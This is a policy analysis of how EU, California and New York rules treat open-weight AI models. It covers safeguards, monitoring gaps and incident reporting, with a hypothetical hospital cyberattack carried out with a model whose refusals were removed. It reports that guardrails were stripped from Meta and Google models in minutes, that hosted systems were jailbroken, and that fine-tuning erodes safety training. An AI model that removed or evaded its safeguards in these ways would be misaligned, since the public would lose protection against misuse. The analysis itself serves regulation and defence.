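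Suppose two companies each have a model that can give serious help to someone making a pathogen. The first hosts its model and protects it with classifiers, account checks and logs. If those reduce the risk enough, it may proceed. The second wants to publish the weights, so it can count only on safeguards that will still work when other people control the model. The Code requires mitigations that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and its examples of such pressure include fine-tuning attacks. If the second company's safeguards fail that test, in practice it can comply only by keeping the weights private, even though it hasn't broken any rule about controlling copies.

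The sentence about robustness ends with the words "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". The rest of the Code supports reading these words to mean that publishing the weights is a reason to demand stronger safeguards. It lists release strategies and "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" among the possible sources of systemic risk, and signatories agree to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating such risk. A supporter of open release could instead read the words as a concession, meaning that regulators should expect from open developers only what is feasible for them.

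This is a real burden on open release, but it comes from a limit on risk that applies to everyone, not from an assumption that deployment is closed. The drafters had thought about open release, since one of their example safeguards is to hold back the weights at first. Some models will be able to meet the limit only if they are offered through a hosted service. One can still argue that the limit is too low.

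The companies partly determine how low it is, since they write their own criteria, though they must justify them. The Code also has them gather information about other models on the market, so an open developer has some room to argue that its release would add little to what people can already do.

The California Legislature set no such limit in SB 53. A large developer must describe how it "approaches" applying mitigations and how it reviews their adequacy when deciding whether to deploy. The lawmakers plainly had open release in mind, since "deploy" includes making a model available for "modification" and "copying". But they wrote that they intended to create more transparency and that safety would depend in part on developers taking due care. A company that assesses a model honestly, follows its own framework and publishes the required summaries can release the weights even if others think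 the risk is too high.

### A model above both thresholds

A hypothetical company with $2 billion in annual revenue has trained a model using 3 × 10^26 operations, thirty times the European threshold and three times the Californian one. The company has signed the Code, plans to publish the weights and will not host the model itself.

Before release, an open-weight company can do everything the texts require. It notifies the European Commission and settles its framework at least two weeks before publication. It tests the model, including after the kind of fine-tuning an attacker would try, and brings in outside evaluators. Under the Commission's Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The company guards the weights in the meantime and sends its risk report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. For California, it publishes a summary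 of its risk assessments, their results and how far outsiders took part, and for New York it files a disclosure statement. This is a lot of work, but a closed company would have to do it too.

Some duties continue after release without becoming harder. The company reviews its framework every year and can retest its own copy whenever better tests appear. It sends California a summary of the risks from its internal use of the model, normally every three months. If the model is among its most capable, the company normally updates the AI Office at least every six months. The Code waives that update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed, but other people may be changing all of these in their own copies.

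Four months later, someone posts a version with the refusals removed, and a criminal uses it to attack a hospital. The company can now only partly perform its duties. It may learn about the altered version from a researcher or the press. It can report what it knows, reassess the model, delete its own listing, ask Hugging Face to take down the altered version, warn hospitals and put better safeguards into the next model. California may not require a report, because a cyberattack counts towards catastrophic risk there only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight, and the damage to one hospital may be far below the statutory level.

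Once a criminal has downloaded a model's weights, the company that published them cannot read his prompts, close his account, put a filter in front of his copy, repair it or get it back. The company also cannot keep copies out of a particular place. New York's RAISE Act covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. A company that hosts its model could in principle refuse customers in New York, but it cannot stop people there from running weights it has published.

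Recalling the copy is the only one of these impossible actions that the texts name as something the company itself might have to do. In the Code, it is one option in a list that ends "as necessary". RAISE also lets a large developer argue that another person was responsible for the harm, which would help a company that had done its own work properly.

### What developers promise in their own frameworks

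SB 53 lets a company decide much of what goes into its framework, and allows a fine of up to $1 million each time the company violates it. An open-weight developer that copies a closed competitor's promises could therefore commit itself to a duty it cannot meet.

Concordia AI helped write both a general framework and, with Tse and colleagues, an open-weight framework. A company that adopted the general framework would break its commitments to identity checks and filters as soon as it published its weights. It could keep its commitments under the open-weight framework, because there it makes the important decisions before anyone downloads the model.

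In mid-2025, Özcan and colleagues found that developers that publish weights had not always taken that approach. Mistral's framework covered only input moderation, which offers no protection when someone else runs the weights. Losing control of the weights does not explain Meta's missing assessment, because the company could have published one on release day. SB 53 now requires every large developer whose model exceeds the law's threshold to provide a summary of such an assessment.

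The California Legislature also banned materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company would take a legal risk if it advertised its model's refusals as protection against bioweapons while knowing that users could remove those refusals with an afternoon of training. A company that keeps its weights closed can describe its model's refusals with more confidence, because users cannot alter the weights unless it lets them.

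### How much of the charge survives

A company can publish the weights of a model above the threshold in SB 53 and RAISE and still meet every duty in both laws. Nothing in LegiScan's summary of SB 315 suggests that Illinois is different. Mozilla's complaint about NIST's draft doesn't apply to these statutes, though it may have been fair in 2024.

Critics who say that safety rules assume closed deployment are partly right about the European Code. A signatory may have to keep private the weights of a model that it could have offered through an API, which favours hosted access for the most dangerous models. But the Code repeatedly refers to downloadable weights and makes allowances for them, so critics would be wrong to blame this on drafters forgetting about open release. Their better argument is that the standard is unfair, either because "sufficiently robust" is too strict a requirement for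 safeguards in open weights or because regulators overrate the safeguards around hosted models.

The class B duties also leave open developers with some legal uncertainty. A regulator could compare an open developer's monitoring with the logs of a hosted service and decide that the monitoring was not "appropriate", and the Code's definition would give the developer only a modest defence. The AI Office could remove much of this uncertainty by publishing examples of adequate monitoring for open-weight models.

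## Monitoring misuse and reporting incidents without seeing use

A developer that oversees a released model has three jobs: monitoring how people use it, investigating when it seems to have contributed to harm, and reporting the harms it knows about. Publishing the weights prevents most monitoring and makes investigation much harder, but hardly affects reporting. An open-weight developer can therefore comply fully with a reporting rule while knowing very little about how people misuse its model.

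### What a host can watch

A developer that hosts its model can watch for misuse through its accounts, classifiers and logs. OpenAI and Anthropic publish threat reports, which describe the groups they have caught and what those groups tried to do. A bank that uses neither company's models can learn from these reports what an AI-assisted scam looks like.

Even a host sees only what users request, not what happens afterward. A request for a polite email about an overdue invoice could come from an accountant or a fraudster, and the host will seldom learn whether anyone paid. A host that has promised not to keep prompts, as Amazon has for Ergo on Bedrock, sees even less.

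None of this reaches a downloaded copy, so the developer has nothing of its own to put in a threat report. The developer can publish a classifier with the weights, and a careful company might install it, but users can trivially disable such tools, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

The developer can still search public sources, and the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code also suggests collecting information about breaches of a model's use restrictions. Such a search could find someone advertising an altered model to criminals, but probably not someone who downloads that model and keeps quiet about it.

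### Investigating when someone else has the evidence

Signatories of the Code agree to investigate the causes and effects of serious incidents. They must eventually supply a root cause analysis covering the outputs that led to the harm, the inputs that produced those outputs, and any safeguards that failed. A host may be able to get much of this from its logs.

The Code asks companies to set up their record-keeping in advance, because by the time a company hears of an incident, the relevant information may be scattered, overwritten or lost. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, gives this as the reason for tracking information continuously. This reasoning doesn't work well for open weights, because the most useful records are on the user's machine and the developer cannot arrange for anyone to keep them.

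The developer can keep an exact copy of every version it published, its test results, and notes on how the model's behavior changes after common modifications. If police recover malicious code, the developer can remove the refusals from its own copy of the model and ask it for similar code. If the model produces it, that shows the model could have written the recovered code, but several other models probably could have too.

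Missing information does not necessarily put the developer in breach of the Code, and the initial report does not need a root cause analysis. But a signatory must also update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days after that. Under the Code, an incident is resolved once the company has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, "if possible", and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. A company that hosts its model might meet this test by retraining a classifier. An open-weight developer cannot change the copies that the attacker and others hold, so on a strict reading it could have to send updates for years. On a more lenient reading, it would only need to warn likely victims and strengthen the next release. The AI Office could settle this with short guidance.

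### Which harms count, and what starts the clock

| Rule | Harm to report | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission's Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Awareness of the model's involvement | 2 days |
| European Commission's Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of weights | Awareness of the model's involvement | 5 days |
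| European Commission's Code | A person's death | Awareness of the model's involvement | 10 days |
| European Commission's Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | Awareness of the model's involvement | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Discovery of the incident | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Discovery of that risk | 24 hours |
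| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | Determination that one has occurred | 72 hours |

The European duty to report incidents comes from Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act, and the Code supplies the deadlines. Article 73 sets a separate duty for high-risk AI systems, which are products rather than the underlying models. The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), does not cover the duty on models.

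SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident covers catastrophic harm, deception of the developer, and death or bodily injury resulting from loss of control of the model or from unauthorized access to, modification of, or theft of its weights. The text published by the New York State Senate has the same definition. The European list sets a much lower threshold. The Code requires a report of even a single death, however it came about, if the model's involvement led to it.

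The American reporting duties apply to frontier developers of any size. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms this for New York, and California's SB 53 has the same scope. In California, however, only large developers face the civil penalty for failing to report.

For a developer that relies on tips, the reporting period may start earlier under the Code than in California. If a researcher emails the company that an attack seems to have involved its model, the Code's period can start as soon as the company suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that the model was a cause. California's period starts when the company discovers an incident, which suggests that it needs stronger evidence.

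Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes a memo that Governor Kathy Hochul issued when she signed the first version of RAISE. The memo gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after they have "made or reached the determination" that it occurred. Under that wording, a company that takes a month to determine that an incident occurred could still report on time. The memo also says that if an unaffiliated third party has modified the model, the developer may describe in its report the limits of what it knows. People thinking only of hosted models would have had little reason to agree on that provision. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the amended act on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

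### Knowledge or occurrence

All of these deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident or, in Europe, has good reason to suspect one. A rule could instead require a report whenever a model contributes to a serious harm, so that a developer that didn't report would break the rule even if it had no way of finding out about the harm.

An open-weight developer could not meet a duty of that kind however much it spent. A host could not fully meet it either, because it doesn't see what its customers do with the model's answers, but it would miss fewer incidents. On its own, Article 55(1)(c) could be read to impose such a duty, because it requires developers to "keep track of" serious incidents. The Code makes the article workable by tying the deadlines to when the developer becomes aware of an incident.

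Rules that require developers to report only the incidents they know about will probably produce few reports about open-weight models, because developers can't report incidents they never hear about.

The seriousness of this problem depends on how hard the developer has to look for incidents. Under the Code, signatories review police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They also tell users, modifiers and companies that build on the model about any direct channels for reporting incidents. A signatory that had done none of this could not excuse failing to report an incident by saying that it had not heard about it.

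California's SB 53 requires less. A large developer must describe in its framework how it approaches "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents", and then follow that framework. A smaller frontier developer must report the incidents it discovers but doesn't have to look for them. A well-funded startup with little revenue could publish the weights of a very capable model, never look for signs of misuse and still comply.

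The shortage of reports could also distort the public's picture of the risks. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives that state's reports, must publish anonymized, aggregated information about them every year from January 2027. New York's equivalent requirement starts in January 2028, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Both states exempt the reports themselves from public-records law, so the summaries may be all that most people see.

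Companies with logs will find more incidents than companies without them, even if people misuse their models equally often. Unless the agencies separate hosted models from downloadable ones, hosted models could look more dangerous because their use is monitored. A developer that searches carefully for misuse could likewise look worse than one that doesn't.

A low number of incident reports about open-weight models would thus tell us little about how safe they are. Özcan and colleagues similarly wrote in 2025 that the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse was no proof of safety. The absence of catastrophes is still better evidence than the absence of reports, because people would notice a catastrophe even if no developer reported it. They might not learn, however, that an AI model had helped to cause it.

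### The hospital attack, from the rented server to the report

In February, the man who wanted attack code for a European hospital's software downloads a version of an open-weight model from which someone has removed the refusals. He runs it on a server rented under a false name. It helps him find a way into the hospital's network, and on 3 March its systems go down for a week. Ambulances have to take patients elsewhere.

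Nobody is well placed to notice the model's part in this. The hub recorded one more download. The company that rents out the server sees a customer using a lot of processing power, which is normal for its customers. It would have seen the prompts if it had been selling access to the model, but it only rents out the machine. The developer sees nothing. The hospital notices the intrusion, but it can't reliably tell from the malicious code which model wrote it, or whether a model wrote it at all.

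On 20 April the police trace the server, copy its disk and find a model under an invented name. A specialist can compare its weights with those of well-known open models to look for the original, because fine-tuning usually leaves most of them close to their original values. Casper and colleagues say that testing whether two models were trained independently takes little computing. Existing methods would work poorly, however, if the attacker had merged several models or trained a different model on the original's outputs.

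If the police never find the server, they have only the malicious code and the traces of the intrusion. Some watermarking methods leave a statistical signal in a model's output, but many of these rely on the software that picks each word, which the attacker can replace. The police probably couldn't identify which model the attacker used.

In this case the specialist succeeds, and the police tell the developer on 6 May. If the developer has signed the Code, it has five days to report a serious cyberattack, so a report on 11 May would be on time, 69 days after the hospital's systems failed. It would have only two days if the disruption to the hospital counted as serious and irreversible. The Code covers harm that a model led to "directly or indirectly", which probably includes harm done with an altered copy. In the report, the developer would name the model, repeat what the police had said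 and state that it did not have the prompts.

If the hospital had been in California, the developer might have had nothing to report, even if a patient had died in a diverted ambulance. One death is far below the threshold for catastrophic risk, and a permissive licence might make the modification authorized. The argument that it was authorized would be weaker under a licence that forbade removing the model's refusals.

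The company that rented out the server has no duty to report under these rules, and the person who removed the refusals probably has none either. The hospital may have to report the intrusion under other laws, but it doesn't know about the model. Only the developer is left to report the incident under these rules, and it is almost the last to find out.

If the attacker had used a hosted model, the police could have asked the company for its records after they found him, and the company could have searched for other people using the same technique. Hosted access still would not have guaranteed a better result, because he could have split his requests among several accounts and made each look harmless.

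### What is known about misuse in practice

The best-documented misuse of open-weight models involves images. Casper and colleagues cite research showing that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They also cite the discovery of language models fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks.

The evidence about images is probably stronger because the image is itself the illegal product, and investigators who find one can study it for signs of how it was made. A fraudulent email written by an AI model may look just like one written by a person.

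Hugging Face hosts thousands of "uncensored" text models, but that number measures supply rather than harm. Some people who download them are criminals, and others are novelists or security testers who are tired of refusals. Download counts are also a poor measure of harm. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote, but automated systems often download the same file repeatedly, and a criminal needs to download it only once.

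Casper and colleagues also examined what open developers say about their own precautions. They identified the ten organizations with the most Hugging Face downloads among those that had released language models in 2025, and read the documentation for each one's most popular model. They also read the documentation for a handful of image and video generators that other researchers had linked to deepfakes. None of it mentioned a method for tracing a model or its modified versions after release. Casper and colleagues caution that companies may take precautions they don't document. Still, tracing is one of the few kinds of monitoring that an open-weight developer can prepare before release, so the documentation would be a natural place to mention it.

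### Who else could watch

The closest substitute for the developer's logs is the logs of cloud companies that run open models and sell access to them. But SB 53 puts its reporting duty on whoever trained the model, and the Code binds the model developers that sign it, so neither requires a cloud company that merely runs someone else's model to report what it sees. Lawmakers could require large hosts to report serious misuse, which would cover many users without restricting the release of weights. Determined attackers would rent a server and run the model themselves, as the man in the hospital case did. The requirement would catch people who are careless or in a hurry, and they are probably most of the people developers catch by monitoring the models they host themselves.

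Companies that build an open model into a product are better at noticing accidents than crimes. If a medical advice tool starts recommending dangerous doses, the company that sells it will hear from its customers. Article 73 of the EU AI Act provides for reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, whether the model inside is open or closed.

Users and researchers can report problems too, if they know where to write and do not fear a lawsuit. SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish, with each new model, a way for people to contact it. The law also opens the state's reporting system to the public, though the Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports and only "may" review everyone else's. The European Code forbids retaliation against independent evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally lets a company delay their findings by no more than 30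 business days.

Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers do not consistently offer researchers this kind of legal protection, and that some put legal or technical obstacles in the way of testing. This is short-sighted, because a company that cannot monitor how its model is used depends on outsiders for that information, and promising not to sue them is a small concession.

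Police and journalists find harms that have victims, whether or not the developer cooperates. But they are slow, and they may establish who carried out an attack without learning which model helped, as in the hospital case.

Tracking altered models on Hugging Face and similar sites could give earlier warning. Researchers have reconstructed family trees of models from the weights alone, but mapping a whole site with current methods would take millions of pairwise comparisons, and users may upload thousands of new models each day. Watermarks inside the weights could make tracking easier, but many become undetectable after common changes, such as fine-tuning or quantization (storing the weights less precisely to save memory).

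Even a perfect map would cover only the models that people upload. It would be useful for showing that someone was offering a model trained to write malware, but it would not show who was using it. Automated scanning already exists on Hugging Face, but for a different purpose. Özcan and colleagues describe a commercial tool, Guardian, that has found vulnerabilities in thousands of open-source models there. Guardian protects downloaders from dangerous files but does little for the victims of someone who downloads a model to misuse it.

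A developer could also distribute software that runs the model and, with the user's permission, sends back usage data, known as telemetry. The developer could then learn which versions people still run, and so whom to warn about a fault. Telemetry would be nearly useless against deliberate misuse, because attackers would decline it or use other software, and the data collected would mostly be about honest users.

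The loss of privacy would depend on what the software sent. Prompts could contain medical records or a lawyer's notes on a case. Bare counts of requests would reveal much less, but they would be almost useless for detecting misuse. Compulsory telemetry would be worse, since it would remove the confidentiality that leads many people to choose open models, and attackers could still avoid it.

The most promising substitute for monitoring use is to start with the victims of misuse. Özcan and colleagues want national cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies to set up teams that look for AI-generated exploit code, model-assisted searches for software flaws and attacks on critical infrastructure. The agencies would classify these incidents in a common way so that countries could compare them. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries, has published a reporting framework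 for this purpose, and the European Commission says that incident monitoring under the AI Act is meant to follow it where possible.

A team like this could investigate an attack the same way whether the model was hosted or downloaded. In the hospital case, the police could have given the team a copy of the altered model in April, before the specialist had worked out where the model came from. If a second hospital's attacker had left the same file on a server, the team could have connected the two attacks and warned other hospitals without waiting for the developer to hear about either.

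## Safeguard robustness and the double-standard objection

Developers cannot watch the copies that other people run, so a rule that permits open release has to rely partly on safeguards inside the model. The European Commission's Code of Practice, for example, expects safeguards to withstand fine-tuning attacks. Open-source advocates call this a double standard. Companies sell access to hosted models even though testers keep finding ways past their safeguards, while regulators expect open-weight models to withstand people who can change the weights.

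### Three ways to treat models equally

Both sides say they want equal treatment, but they mean different things by it. A rule could hold every model to any of these standards:

- As-shipped standard: every model faces the same harmful requests, in the form in which its developer provides it, and must reach the same pass mark.
- Modification standard: every model's safeguards must hold against anything its users are able to do to it.
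- Expected-harm standard: the harm that a release is likely to add must stay below the same limit for every model.

Suppose a man wants attack code for a hospital's software. Under the as-shipped standard, an assessor types his request into the hosted model's app and into an unmodified copy of the open-weight model, and compares the answers. Under the modification standard, the assessor may do whatever the man could do. With the hosted model, that means rewording the request, opening new accounts and using the company's fine-tuning service if it sells one. With the open-weight model, it also means retraining the weights. Under the expected-harm standard, the assessor estimates how many people like him will try, how many will succeed, how much damage they will do and how much of it they would have done without the model.

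The as-shipped standard is the easiest to apply and looks the fairest, but attackers can modify an open-weight model after its release. The modification standard is worded the same for everyone, but it is much harder for open developers to meet because their users can change the model more. The expected-harm standard comes closest to what the public cares about, but nobody can measure expected harm directly. The European Code uses the modification standard when it asks for robust safeguards, and its overall limit on risk resembles the expected-harm standard.

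### The case that open developers can make

An advocate of open release could argue that regulators hold open-weight developers to a stricter standard than companies that sell hosted access. In this argument, every hosted company knows that people can get past its safeguards, because its own testers do it. Regulators let the company carry on because they believe that filters, logs and bans keep the remaining risk low, although outsiders see little evidence of how well those measures work. But an open-weight developer has to show that its safeguards survive retraining, which nobody has yet managed reliably.

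Kapoor, Bommasani and their co-authors made a milder version of this point in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They asked assessors to evaluate a host's defences rather than assume that closed releases are "intrinsically more safe".

Testers have confirmed that the safeguards on hosted models fail. Whether they fail as badly as the safeguards in open-weight models depends on the company and the kind of harm.

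### Safeguards in open-weight models

In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety group, tested altered versions of downloadable models from Meta and Google. The Irish Times also published the newspaper's report, as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The Financial Times removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, using publicly available software and no specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions that the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of a poison. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about a chemical attack, wrote code for stealing credit card details and produced stories depicting child sexual abuse.

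The software's developer told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, and that these had been downloaded 13 million times. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's newer Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

The test is good evidence that the safeguards were gone, but weak evidence of how dangerous the models were. The article gives no assessment of whether the answers were accurate or better than web search results. Both models were also more than a year old.

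Neither company claimed that its safeguards would hold. Google called their removal "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and said it evaluates its models rigorously before launch. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said it does not release versions that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations. Both replies rely on something like the expected-harm standard, arguing in effect that even if users can remove the safeguards, the resulting model isn't dangerous enough to withhold.

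Safeguards can also weaken by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data eroded a model's safety training. A hospital that fine-tuned a model on its discharge letters could make it refuse less often, and a test of the model as shipped would not detect the change either.

How much an attacker gains by removing a model's safeguards depends on what the model can do. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous capability more in larger models. If so, tests on small, old models understate the problem for the next generation of models.

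### Safeguards around hosted models

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of tests, up to late 2025, in which the institute's staff posed as attackers. They found a universal jailbreak (an attack that works across a range of harmful requests) in every system they tested. Under these attacks, the systems reliably gave answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

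An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that unlocked one leading system's answers about biological misuse. With another leading system, released six months later, an expert spent more than seven hours and had to develop a new attack. The institute expects a novice would take far longer.

Companies have built stronger safeguards against biological misuse than against most other kinds. The institute's testers often found the other safeguards much easier to get past, and some harmful requests needed no jailbreak at all. Some recent systems were vulnerable to basic, publicly available attacks. More capable models weren't reliably safer. In data from a public competition, capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack, so the institute attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into safeguards.

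In the institute's direct comparison, its experts broke open-weight models far faster than well-defended hosted ones. But open-weight models took them about as long to break as hosted models from less careful companies, or hosted models given requests outside the best-protected subjects. A regulator who assumed that a hosted model had strong safeguards would therefore often be wrong.

Kimi K3's safeguards failed in government tests in July 2026, when the model was still available only as a hosted service. Tse and colleagues, who want stricter limits for open models, concede that customers can use fine-tuning services to override hosted models' safeguards.

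All these results concern how hard it is to get past the safeguards once, and leave out the repairs and bans that may follow. According to the Financial Times article, skilled groups have bypassed the safeguards of the most advanced closed models, but people with little technical knowledge can download an altered open model.

Tse and colleagues make the same point about kinds of attacker. They distinguish ordinary users, who rely on tools other people have made, from skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources comparable to the model developer's. An ordinary user doesn't need the skill to alter a large model if a professional team has already altered one and published the result. So a safeguard that stops nearly everyone may still fail to protect the public if it doesn't stop the few people who would share their work.

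### Two models that pass the same test

An example with invented numbers shows what an as-shipped test leaves out. Two models are equally good at helping someone break into a computer network. An assessor sends each 100 harmful requests. Each model complies with five, the most the rule allows, so both pass.

After release, 1,000 people try to misuse each model. Each person makes up to 40 attempts and stops after one success. Every attempt has a 5 per cent chance of working, as in the test. One model is hosted, and after each failed attempt the company has a 10 per cent chance of banning the user, who then gives up. The other is open-weight, and nobody can ban its users.

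Someone using the open-weight model fails 40 times in a row with probability 0.95 to the power of 40, or about 13 per cent. The chance of succeeding at least once is therefore 87 per cent. Someone using the hosted model gets another attempt only if the last one failed and no ban followed, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. If s is the chance that an attempt works, b the chance of a ban after a failure and n the largest number of attempts, the chance of succeeding at least once is

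s × (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r), where r = (1 − s) × (1 − b).

For the hosted model this comes to 34 per cent. The table adds some variations.

| Invented case | Chance of a ban after each failure | Chance that one person succeeds | Successes among 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, careful monitoring | 10% | 34% | 344 |
| Hosted, weak monitoring | 2% | 68% | 683 |
| Hosted, no monitoring | 0% | 87% | 871 |
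| Open-weight, safeguards left in place | 0% | 87% | 871 |
| Open-weight, safeguards removed | 0% | 100% (assumed) | 1,000 |

With careful monitoring, the hosted model produces about 40 per cent as many successes as the open-weight model, although the two got identical test results. The gap widens if users remove the open model's safeguards. But the hosted model's whole advantage comes from the bans, so a company that never bans anyone does no better than an open-weight developer whose users leave the safeguards in place.

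Bans also matter less if banned users can easily return. If everyone the careful host bans can open two more accounts, with up to 40 attempts on each, the chance of success rises from 34 to 72 per cent. A company that checks identities would therefore deserve more credit than one that accepts any email address.

The 5 per cent success rate is not absurdly high. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported that sophisticated attackers succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to work, each would have a just under 7 per cent chance of success. The comparison is loose, because the update gives its figure alongside results on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so their attempts aren't independent.

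Expected harm depends on more than the number of successes. A host may later discover a successful attacker and cut him off before he does much damage, and it can stop the same trick from working for others. However, many people cannot run a very large open-weight model. If only 300 of the 1,000 people could afford a suitable server, the altered open model would produce at most 300 successes, fewer than the carefully monitored hosted model. This limit would disappear if someone offered the altered model as an online service.

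### What a release adds

The example also assumes that the 1,000 people have no other tool they could use. If they can already download an equally capable model without safeguards, publishing another one adds little or nothing to the harm. This is the argument from marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond that already posed by existing models and other tools.

Kapoor, Bommasani and their co-authors developed the argument into a method for assessing open models. They borrowed from threat modelling in computer security, in which analysts spell out who might attack a system and how. Their six steps could apply to the hospital attack like this:

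1. Identify the threat. A criminal with modest skills wants to break into the hospital's network and needs working attack code.
2. Estimate the existing risk. Criminals already attack hospitals with other software and with closed models.
3. List the existing defences, such as security updates, backups and staff who watch the network.
4. Look for evidence that the open model adds risk beyond these. It might find flaws that cheaper tools miss, or let someone succeed who would otherwise have failed.
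5. Ask how easily defenders can adapt. The hospital might use the same model to find the flaw first.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties, such as whether the hospital has anyone to run the model.

They applied the method to seven earlier studies of misuse and found only one complete. The other six did not show on their own that open models had increased the risk to society, though they weren't necessarily wrong.

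The answer also depended on the kind of misuse. In February 2024 they judged that using open models to find software flaws added little risk, because attackers and defenders had used automated tools for years. They also doubted that a host could reliably tell an attacker's search for flaws from a defender's. For sexual images of real people made without their consent, they judged the added risk considerable. Open image models could depict a particular person, needed little computing power and had already caused documented harm.

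The judgment about software flaws is now old. It assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically as models improved. In April 2026 Anthropic said its Claude Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in "every major operating system and every major web browser", according to the Financial Times article. Mythos was not open-weight, but open models trail closed ones in cyber capability by only months. Open models might still add little risk, because defenders can use them too, but establishing that would take a new assessment.

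The evidence on how models compare with a web search has also changed. The 2024 paper cited two studies in which language models did not significantly increase access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone. The UK AI Security Institute later asked non-experts to write laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used leading models as for those who had only the internet. This result undermines the claim that models merely repeat what anyone can look up, but it doesn't show how many more people could make a weapon, because writing a protocol isn't the same as carrying it out in a laboratory.

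Developers have begun to make such comparisons themselves, as OpenAI did before publishing its open-weight gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management of Open-Weight* (2026), gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge, and the open-weight DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 did about as well.

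The open models are the more relevant comparison. If people can already download something equally capable, another downloadable model changes little. If only a closed model can do the same, publishing the weights removes the accounts, filters and bans that restricted its use. Tse and colleagues blur this distinction when they propose basing the strictness of testing on a comparison with the best closed models. A release that exceeds those models would get the most intensive testing, one that matches them would get standard tests, and one well below them would get lighter treatment. But a release that matches a carefully guarded closed model could add more risk than their middle category suggests.

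The marginal-risk argument also applies to hosted models. If an equally capable model without safeguards can be downloaded, a host achieves little by banning a determined criminal, who can switch to that model. Strict safeguards on a hosted model do the most good when it can do something that open models cannot.

### When small steps add up

A developer can truthfully say that its model is only slightly more dangerous than the open models already available. Once that model is released, the next developer can say the same of its own model, because the comparison now includes the first developer's.

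Suppose, with invented numbers again, that existing open models contribute to 100 successful attacks a year, and that a regulator permits any release that would raise the total by no more than 5 per cent. After ten releases that each use the full allowance, the total is 163. After twenty, it is 265, even though the regulator applied the rule correctly every time. Tse and colleagues, drawing on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, warn of this kind of accumulation. They ask developers to review periodically whether the overall trend in capability has changed the right threshold for release.

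Özcan and colleagues made a related criticism of the gpt-oss release. OpenAI had concluded that the model was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing ones, but they objected that the company had compared it against a changing baseline, under its own framework and without outside oversight. Within weeks of the release, DeepSeek and Alibaba had published models of similar capability without comparable evaluations.

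Something similar can happen without any sequence of steps. If two companies are about to publish equally dangerous models, each can say that the other's release will make its own harmless. Both are correct if both publish, but the capability stays out of public reach if neither does.

A regulator could keep total risk from creeping upward unnoticed by fixing the baseline, for example by comparing every new model with the open models available on a particular date. But a fixed baseline eventually blocks releases with little gain in safety. Once a Chinese company has published a powerful model, stopping a European company from publishing a weaker one protects hardly anyone, and the European company's customers lose the benefits. The 2024 paper warns that its method doesn't weigh a release's benefits against its risks, and a fixed baseline doesn't either.

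It makes more sense to use each baseline for a different decision. Comparing a model with what is available now shows whether blocking its release would help. Comparing it with what was available on a fixed date shows how much risk has built up since then, which governments need to know when they decide how much to spend on defence. The first model that would give the public a dangerous capability deserves the closest scrutiny, because its developer cannot argue that people already have that capability. Later developers can make that argument even if the first release was a mistake, since nobody can undo it.

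Accumulated capability does less harm if society adapts in time. Under the method Tse and colleagues propose, the limit depends partly on what society can absorb, so a model that is too dangerous this year might be acceptable once hospitals have repaired their software and DNA suppliers screen orders. The UK AI Security Institute similarly argues that strong safeguards on the most capable and widely used systems can delay the point at which dangerous uses become cheap and common, giving defenders time. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds only limited evidence about which measures make society more resilient, so a developer shouldn't assume that defences will improve as fast as models do.

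### Defences outside the model

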